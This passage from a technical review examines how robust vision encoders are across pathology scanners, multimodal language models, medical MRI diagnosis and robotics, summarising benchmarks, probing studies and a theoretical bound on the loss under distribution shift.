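*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) introduced ScanGen, which trains a small network on top of a frozen encoder, together with a classifier for mutations in EGFR, a gene that matters in lung cancer treatment. The loss pulls together embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners and pushes apart embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner. The classifier also needs mutation labels, which came from 1,144 public slides.

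The measure of disagreement between scanners was the standard deviation of a specimen's scores divided by the absolute value of their mean. ScanGen lowered this for all five encoders, from 0.389 to 0.121 for Phikon but only from 0.450 to 0.414 for Prov-GigaPath. The AUC rose for every encoder, by 0.011 to 0.034. This matters because the disagreement measure can fall even when the scanners differ as much as before. For example, scores of 0.9 and 1.1 give 0.10, and adding 1 to each score lowers this to 0.05, although the scanners still differ by 0.2.

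The choice of scanners matters as well as their number. Training on three of the six improved agreement across all six by 27%, but pairing two similar Leica models helped little. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) avoid rescanning by training a small adapter on images with strong artificial changes (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*). They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information, but artificial changes may not cover the changes a real scanner makes.

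Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten encoders and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Nine of the ten also improved their average score on gene activity, and all ten improved their average across 63 slide-level tasks. One of the robustness tests used data from five Dutch hospitals that were not included in the training. For the four strongest encoders that both teams treated, the index is within 0.02 of SPECTRA's, which makes it less likely that either result is a fluke.

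Filiot and colleagues have not published their loss function or training data, so other groups cannot repeat the work or check whether the data overlap with the tests. They released two of the ten encoders, which others can test. They report no trade-off between robustness and performance, and most of their overall scores support this. But calibration error rose for five of the ten encoders, in most cases slightly.

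One-slide calibration requires the least from a new hospital. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) uses other regions of a slide to estimate how its scanner has shifted the embedding of the region of interest. The method compares those regions with similar ones from a reference scanner, predicts the shift with a formula fitted to slides scanned on both devices, and subtracts it from the embedding. The user does not have to know which scanner made the image, and the encoder does not need that information as input.

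The correction reduced the average distance to the reference scanner's embedding by 16.3% to 38.5%. Little of this improvement depended on the particular slide. When Hou and Huang took the comparison regions from an unrelated slide on the same scanner, the improvement shrank by only 6.3% to 8.9%. For one of the two encoders, a simpler correction that ignored the rest of the slide brought the embeddings closer on average, although it made more individual regions worse.

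They did not test whether the correction improves diagnosis. They had planned to study prostate biopsies, but too few patients had enough suitable tissue. A shorter distance alone is weak evidence of improvement, because Liu and colleagues destroyed CLIP's ability to tell classes apart when they made its embeddings almost unaffected by compression.

### Checking for lost biology

Any correction that compares hospitals may remove medical information along with the hospital's trace, as de Jong and colleagues pointed out. Rescanning the same slide largely avoids this problem. Restaining does not avoid it completely, because the different stains in PLISM come from neighbouring sections, which do not contain exactly the same cells. SPECTRA may therefore teach an encoder to ignore some real local differences.

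On TCGA-uniform, a task with 32 classes, accuracy fell after adaptation in 20 of 21 combinations of encoder and classifier, by an average of 5 points. In TCGA, each code for the source of a tissue sample stands for one institution and one cancer type, so information about the source can reveal the diagnosis. The fall may mean that the encoders stopped using this shortcut, which would be good, or that they lost biological detail. SPECTRA's developers say their experiments cannot distinguish the two.

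Nearest neighbours from other hospitals help show whether retraining removed biological information, because a hospital shortcut cannot make them match. With H-optimus-0 on TCGA, the share of these neighbours with the right cancer type fell from 91.7% to 87.7% after retraining. This suggests that the encoder lost some biological information, but the share could also have fallen only because retraining let more tiles from other hospitals, including less similar ones, in among the nearest neighbours.

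Researchers could use Carretero and colleagues' experiment to separate these explanations by looking at the results for each strength of correlation between hospital and diagnosis, instead of the average. When hospital and diagnosis are unrelated in training, the shortcut is useless, so any loss of accuracy in that case must have another cause. The table gives invented accuracies for two corrections.

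| Correlation in training | No correction | Correction 1 | Correction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 88% | 81% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Average over the range | 79.5% | 86.5% | 79.8% |

Correction 2 lowers accuracy by 8 points when there is no shortcut to remove, even though it looks harmless on average. A hospital with balanced training data would be better off without it. Researchers should also report this comparison for each diagnosis, because the embeddings could lose the information needed to identify a rare tumour with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

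In a stronger study, two hospitals would exchange tissue. Each would cut neighbouring sections from its own patients' samples, process one set itself and send the other to its partner, so that every patient had slides from both laboratories. A good correction should make the embeddings of each patient's two slides more alike, while preserving the differences between the hospitals' patients and the embeddings' ability to predict tumour grade or survival. If the embeddings also become worse at distinguishing tumour grades, the correction has removed biological information.

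## Tests of how encoder weaknesses reach larger systems

Someone who asks a chatbot about a photograph sees the answer but not the encoder's embedding of the photograph. Whether a more robust encoder improves the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses that embedding.

A multimodal language model processes an image in three stages. The encoder turns it into patch embeddings. A small network called the connector converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then reads them together with the question. For an image *x* and a question *q*,

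answer = *L*(*C*(*f*(*x*)), *q*)

where *f* is the encoder, *C* the connector and *L* the language model. Connectors differ in how much they compress. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compare three open models. LLaVA keeps all 576 patch vectors and expands each from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, Idefics2 reduces the 576 vectors to 64, and Qwen2.5-VL merges them in groups of four, which leaves 144.

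If the ranger's chatbot mislabels a deer in an infrared image as a boar, probes trained to recognise the animal at different points in the system can help locate the failure.

| Failure | Probe before the connector | Probe after the connector | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information never encoded | Misses the deer | Misses the deer | Boar |
| Information lost in the connector | Finds the deer | Misses the deer | Boar |
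| Information present but unused | Finds the deer | Finds the deer | Boar |

The diagnosis can be wrong because a linear probe can miss information that a language model could still extract. The probe can also succeed by chance or through a shortcut.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for visible details that CLIP fails to encode. They searched ImageNet and LAION for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's embeddings but below 0.6 in DINOv2's. They found the difference in each pair by eye and wrote questions about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Their benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images.

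Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. The open models of the time, including LLaVA-1.5, scored below that. GPT-4V and Gemini scored above it, but GPT-4V still scored more than 50 points below people, who answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

The team also sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested CLIP-style encoders on them without a language model. OpenAI's CLIP at 336 pixels matched 20.0% of the pairs to the right captions, and the best encoder matched 39.3%. Larger networks and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and the state of an object. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both built on CLIP encoders, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7.

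This correlation is based on nine patterns, some of which may be hard for any model. DINOv2 also has an advantage on these pairs, because the team used it to select them. Tong and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the encoder. When they mixed DINOv2 features into LLaVA, it answered more MMVP questions correctly but became worse at following instructions. Giving the language model patch vectors from both CLIP and DINOv2, interleaved by position, improved its answers without making it worse at following instructions. At least some of LLaVA's errors therefore came from CLIP.

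Open models have improved since then. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) reports MMVP accuracies of 53% for LLaVA-1.5, 63% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 75% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. These figures appear to count single questions, so they are not comparable with the 2024 pair scores. A model that gave the same answer for both images in every pair could get half the questions right and still score zero on pairs. Zhang's figures are also weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026, which are much newer than the models tested.

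### Probes on both sides of the connector

In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the encoder with the full model on the same images. Their benchmark, V2R-Bench, has 428,000 images in which software has moved, resized or rotated an object or replaced its background. They tested 21 models on two basic tasks, naming an object from 90 classes and saying which of eight directions an arrow points in.

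In the team's examples, changes in size and background shifted the encoder's most probable classes and the language model's most probable next words together. The team concluded that the full model inherits the encoder's weakness. This is plausible, but both could also shift because the change makes the object harder to recognise at every stage.

They also trained linear probes before and after the connector. Guessing would give about 1% for objects and 12.5% for directions.

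| Model | Objects, before | Objects, after | Directions, before | Directions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.2% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 11.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.6% | 14.1% | 91.2% | 20.7% |
| InternVL | 22.1% | 13.2% | 96.4% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 22.2% | 11.9% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.6% | 65.9% | 100% | 100% |

Fan and colleagues interpret the large drops as irrecoverable loss of information, which is too strong a conclusion for LLaVA-1.5. Their probe could not recover directions from the connector's output, but the full model answered 40 to 51% of the direction questions correctly in their main comparison. The language model receives the image only through the connector, so some of the information must have survived in a form the probe could not detect. In a separate test by position, LLaVA-1.5 scored only 15 to 18%, still slightly above guessing.

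Qwen2-VL fails differently. A probe on its connector's output recognised every direction, but the full model was right only 40 to 51% of the time. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on this exact task. Even so, a better encoder could hardly help, because the direction is already easy to read from the connector's output.

Some failures occur even without an image. In one test, six language models were given scenes as grids of text, without background words. They named the object correctly at least 85% of the time but gave its coordinates correctly at most 5.5% of the time.

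Li and colleagues measured the effect of the connector by comparing each image's nearest neighbours before and after it. For *k* neighbours, the overlap is

overlap = (neighbours in both lists) / *k*

If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 0.67. The team then used the vectors to search for photographs of the same bird species.

| Model | Neighbour overlap | Nearest image shows the right species, before | After |
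|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 4.2% | 10.7% |

Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed the images' nearest neighbours most, yet it more than doubled search accuracy. A low overlap between the neighbours before and after the connector therefore does not necessarily mean that information was lost. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen's vectors improve because its developers kept training the encoder together with the rest of the model, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen.

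The team also trained networks to reconstruct each patch's original embedding from the connector's output. In one example, LLaVA misread a number in a photograph, and several of the patches that showed the number were among the hardest to reconstruct. Poor reconstruction helps locate where detail may have been lost, although it can also result from limitations of the reconstruction network.

### Answers that ignore recorded evidence

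Zhang tested whether a model's answer reacts when the relevant part of an image changes. The study blurs the region that a question is about and compares the probabilities *p* of possible next words for the original image with the probabilities *q* for the blurred one:

visual sensitivity = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Zhang counts an answer as insensitive if its sensitivity is below 0.05. For example, if blurring a spoon lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80% and raises that of "no" from 10% to 20%, the sensitivity is 0.037. Across six open models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the answers were insensitive.

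The main experiment used 83 examples on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive. Linear probes on the six models' own encoders distinguished blurred from original images with 72 to 79% accuracy, so the encoders' outputs contained information about the blur. But the models' most probable next word changed in 2 to 11% of cases.

Ignoring blur is not always a mistake, however, because a robust model should still detect a spoon that remains recognisable. The probe also only had to detect the blur, which is much like detecting a compression setting, rather than identify the spoon. On one benchmark about whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of examples with the lowest sensitivity and on none of the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, the pattern was reversed, with errors on 15% of the lowest fifth and 25% of the highest.

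Zhang's headline measure also overstates the disconnect. It subtracts the share of changed answers from probe accuracy, which gives a gap of 66 to 71 points. But random guessing would be right half the time, so the gap would be 39 to 48 points even if the encoder had registered nothing. Because Zhang probed only the encoder's output, the results don't show whether the connector lost the information or the language model didn't use it.

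In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) probed the image vectors inside the language model, after the connector. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 ordinary photographs. At each layer, they converted the vectors for the object's patches into a ranking of words. If the right answer was "red", the layer's score depended on how many other colours ranked below it. A small classifier combined the scores from all layers, and a second probe checked whether the model had located the object.

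The probes found the evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes can be wrong, the team also calculated a lower limit. Let *u* be the true share of errors with evidence present, *m* the share in which the probe finds none, and *n* the share in which it finds none after noise has obscured the object. They assume that the probe would miss at least as often when evidence is truly absent as it does on the noisy images. The errors without evidence then contribute at least *n*(1 − *u*) to *m*, so

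*u* ≥ 1 − *m*/*n*

For LLaVA, *m* is 15.6%, and the reported limit of 77.5% implies an *n* of about 69%. Qwen's limit is 61.0%.

They then increased the models' attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but most errors remained, and the method requires someone to mark the object beforehand.

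Other studies reach a similar conclusion using different methods. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared multimodal models with their own encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. The full models often scored close to chance, although the visual information remained readable throughout the model. Fine-tuning only the language model helped more than fine-tuning only the encoder or only the connector. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that models often attend to the right part of an image while giving a wrong answer. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models kept their answer to a familiar visual illusion even after an edit to the image made that answer wrong.

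### When a new encoder would help

The results from V2R-Bench and the insensitivity study are compatible, because within a single model an encoder's mistake can carry through to the answer for one picture, and the language model can ignore a correct embedding for another. Tong and colleagues chose images that CLIP confuses, and Zhang's main test used examples on which one model's answer hardly changed, so neither selection shows how common these failures are in ordinary use.

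Veikherman and colleagues' sample of ordinary errors gives a better estimate, but it covers only simple attributes and two older models. When they added noise to the objects in LLaVA's original errors, the share of errors with detectable evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4% at the highest noise level. A better encoder may therefore matter more for a dark or blurred picture than for a clear one, if the picture still contains the information.

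The language model can sometimes make up for a weak encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) limited how much context passed between the image vectors in three CLIP-based models, and the language model largely recovered the lost performance (*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*). *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that some image vectors inside the language model were better for matching points between pictures than the vectors it received.

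According to *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), a multimodal model can fail to recognise a concept that its encoder and language model both represent if the concept is missing from the paired images and text used to connect them. A chatbot might therefore fail to recognise an unusual deer species that its encoder distinguishes well. Training on a few captioned pictures of the species could then fix the problem with less effort than replacing the encoder.

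The ranger could estimate how much a new encoder would help by running probes on pictures the system got wrong. Suppose probes trained on other pictures identify the animal in 80 of 100 such pictures before the connector and in 75 after it (invented figures). The ranger could then attribute about 20 errors to the encoder, five to the connector and 75 to the language model. These numbers would be rough, because with three species a probe could get many pictures right by guessing. But they would be a reason to improve the language model's use of images before replacing the encoder, which would also require retraining the connector.

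### A limit on the loss under shift

In *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, Oh et al. (2025) analyze the model as a whole, rather than probing individual components, and derive an upper limit on how much a shift can harm it.

They start from mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing the image and question reduces uncertainty about the response. Some datasets have more varied correct answers than others, so they subtract the value for those answers:

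effective mutual information = *I*(input; model's response) − *I*(input; correct response)

Let *P* be the familiar data and *Q* the shifted data. The loss is the effective mutual information on *P* minus that on *Q*. In the simplest version of the theorem,

loss ≤ *H* · [√*D*(images) + √*D*(questions)] + 8Δ^(1/4)

*D* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between *P* and *Q*, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. *H* is the largest combined uncertainty of the correct response and the model's response for any input. Δ measures how much the overall mix of the model's responses differs from the mix of correct ones, summed over both datasets. The possible loss is larger when the images or questions have changed more, when responses are more uncertain, and when the model's responses already differ from the correct ones.

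Suppose *H* is 5, *D* is 0.04 for images and zero for questions, and Δ is 0.0001 (invented values). The limit is 5 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8. If the images did not change at all, the limit would still be 0.8, because the fourth root of a tiny Δ is much larger than Δ itself. The limit can therefore be much higher than the actual loss.

The simple version also assumes that the relationships between images, questions and correct answers stay the same. A new camera breaks this assumption, since the same question comes with different-looking images. The general version of the theorem adds terms for changes in which images accompany each question, which questions accompany each image, and which answers are correct.

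Oh and colleagues tested the simple version on four LLaVA models under 34 artificial and 27 natural shifts. The artificial shifts combined blur or frost with typing errors or replaced words. The natural shifts combined everyday images, with three degrees of difference from the familiar data, with questions in English and six other languages. Only three of the 27 natural shifts changed the images alone. The estimated loss correlated with the estimated limit at 0.75 under artificial shifts and 0.57 under natural ones.

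These correlations suggest that the limit can help rank shifts by risk, but they do not make it an accurate forecast for a particular hospital or camera. Effective mutual information was also only moderately correlated with how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's response to a reference answer (rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 under natural shifts). Because the formula does not separate the encoder from the language model, it cannot show which one to improve.

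### Newer models on changed images

*VLM Robustness*, a set of preliminary research notes, is the closest match to the earlier ImageNet comparisons. It tests more than 60 multimodal models and more than 60 encoders on ImageNet and five natural shifts, with questions that offer the correct class and four similar ones. It reports that multimodal models lose less accuracy under shift on average than encoders do, and that models built on SigLIP are more robust than those built on CLIP. Changing the prompt or the image resolution did not move models off their trend line between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift.

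If these results hold up, the choice of encoder has a lasting effect on the whole system. But it is unclear from the notes why multimodal models are more robust, and the ranking of encoders may partly reflect other differences between the models. Encoders pretrained separately on web data also rank above those trained together with the language model. Qwen's jointly trained encoder did well in the connector tests, but the two results are compatible because an encoder can pass on its information well and still be less robust to a new kind of image.

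Robustness is also different from accuracy. *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) points out that large multimodal models often classify images less accurately than the much smaller CLIP and SigLIP. If the ranger only needs to name the animal, a probe might therefore work better than a chatbot.

A November 2026 test shows that visual changes still greatly reduce the accuracy of recent open models. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) used a language model to add details to image captions, an image generator to draw the results, and an object detector to check that the right object was still present. From each set of images, they kept the one that was hardest for a weaker model, then added another detail and repeated the process up to three times. Accuracy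 fell by about 45% in image classification and 23% in answering questions about images.

The images were also hard for models that were not used to choose them, including classifiers built on CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. This suggests that different encoders share some weaknesses. But as with ImageNet-A, the selection makes the drop in accuracy larger than it would be on ordinary pictures. The images are also artificial, and some are strange, such as a dragonfly surrounded by tiny planets. The test does not estimate how much accuracy would drop with a new camera, or show whether the encoder or the language model caused the wrong answers.

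Results for a particular model go out of date quickly. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) tests multimodal models on visual and other tasks that expose their weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21 to 31 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark's three broad groups of tasks. This is a reason to be cautious about any study of the older model, including the medical one below.

### Medical images

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on distinguishing two kinds of brain tumour in MRI scans from 90 patients. Half the patients had glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, and half had tumours that had spread from elsewhere in the body. The models could also answer that they were unsure. In separate tests, the researchers then reversed the order of the image slices or swapped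 the order in which the prompt named the two diagnoses.

| Model and type of scan | Original accuracy | Answer changed, slices reversed | Answer changed, diagnoses swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T1 with contrast | 80.0% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T2 | 63.3% | 21.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4, T1 with contrast | 72.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 52.2% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| MedGemma, T1 with contrast | 63.6% | 23.9% | 59.1% |
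| MedGemma, T2 | 47.8% | 48.9% | 67.8% |

Swapping the diagnoses leaves the images untouched, so a more robust encoder would probably not prevent those changes. MedGemma was the least stable of the four models and the only one adapted to medicine, so medical training evidently does not guarantee that a model will base its answer on the scan.

The researchers also removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, and models still named one of the two diagnoses in up to 76.1% of cases. Such a model could give a confident diagnosis even if a scan had missed the tumour.

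All the scans came from 1.5-tesla Siemens machines, so the study does not show how the models respond to a new scanner. Reversing the slices changed 14.4% of GPT-5.4's answers, so a similar rate of changes on another scanner would not by itself show that the scanner was the cause. To test that, researchers would have to compare the same patients on both scanners, keeping the slice order and prompt fixed.

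Multimodal models can also learn shortcuts from text. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) notes that both chest X-rays and their written reports can contain signals specific to one dataset. A model might therefore associate a diagnosis with a hospital's reporting style as well as with its scanner. An encoder unaffected by visual differences between hospitals would remove only the visual shortcut.

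### Robots and vehicles

Robots add another difficulty because each action affects what the camera sees next. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, the robot completes 61% of its attempts. If a change of lighting lowers the success rate per step to 97%, it completes only 22%. A robot that can correct its mistakes would do better, so a small loss in recognition can have a large or negligible effect depending on the task.

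*What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 pretrained vision models on simulated robot tasks with changes in lighting, surface texture and distracting objects. Encoders designed for robot manipulation were not reliably more robust than the others. Among vision transformers, the best predictor of success under these changes was how well the encoder's attention separated objects from the background, which was a better predictor than ImageNet accuracy. This suggests that robot developers should not choose an encoder by its classification scores alone, though most of the evidence comes from simulation.

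No encoder can fully compensate for severely degraded underwater images. In *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions*, Alam (2026) used a frozen DINOv2 to recognise objects photographed in a test pool, after artificially darkening, discolouring, clouding and blurring the pictures. At the most severe level, accuracy averaged over the classes was 46.1% with the camera alone and 61.5% when the system also used sonar. After training on all levels of degradation, the system increased the weight of the sonar from 14.2% on clear pictures to 41.3% on the worst ones.

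Alam compared how well the systems recognised objects, but did not test whether a robot could steer better. The sonar readings also stayed unchanged while the pictures got worse, which may be too favourable to the combined system. But the result illustrates why a second sensor can be more useful than a better encoder when cloudy water hides the object from the camera.

Driving systems need to locate the road and other vehicles as well as recognize them, and classification tests may not reveal errors in location. In Liu and colleagues' test of common image changes, simulated frost only slightly affected DINOv2's classification but clearly worsened its depth estimates. That test used indoor scenes, but the result is a reason to check a driving system's distance estimates and object outlines in real snow, and in cities absent from its training data, even if its encoder scores well on altered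 photographs.
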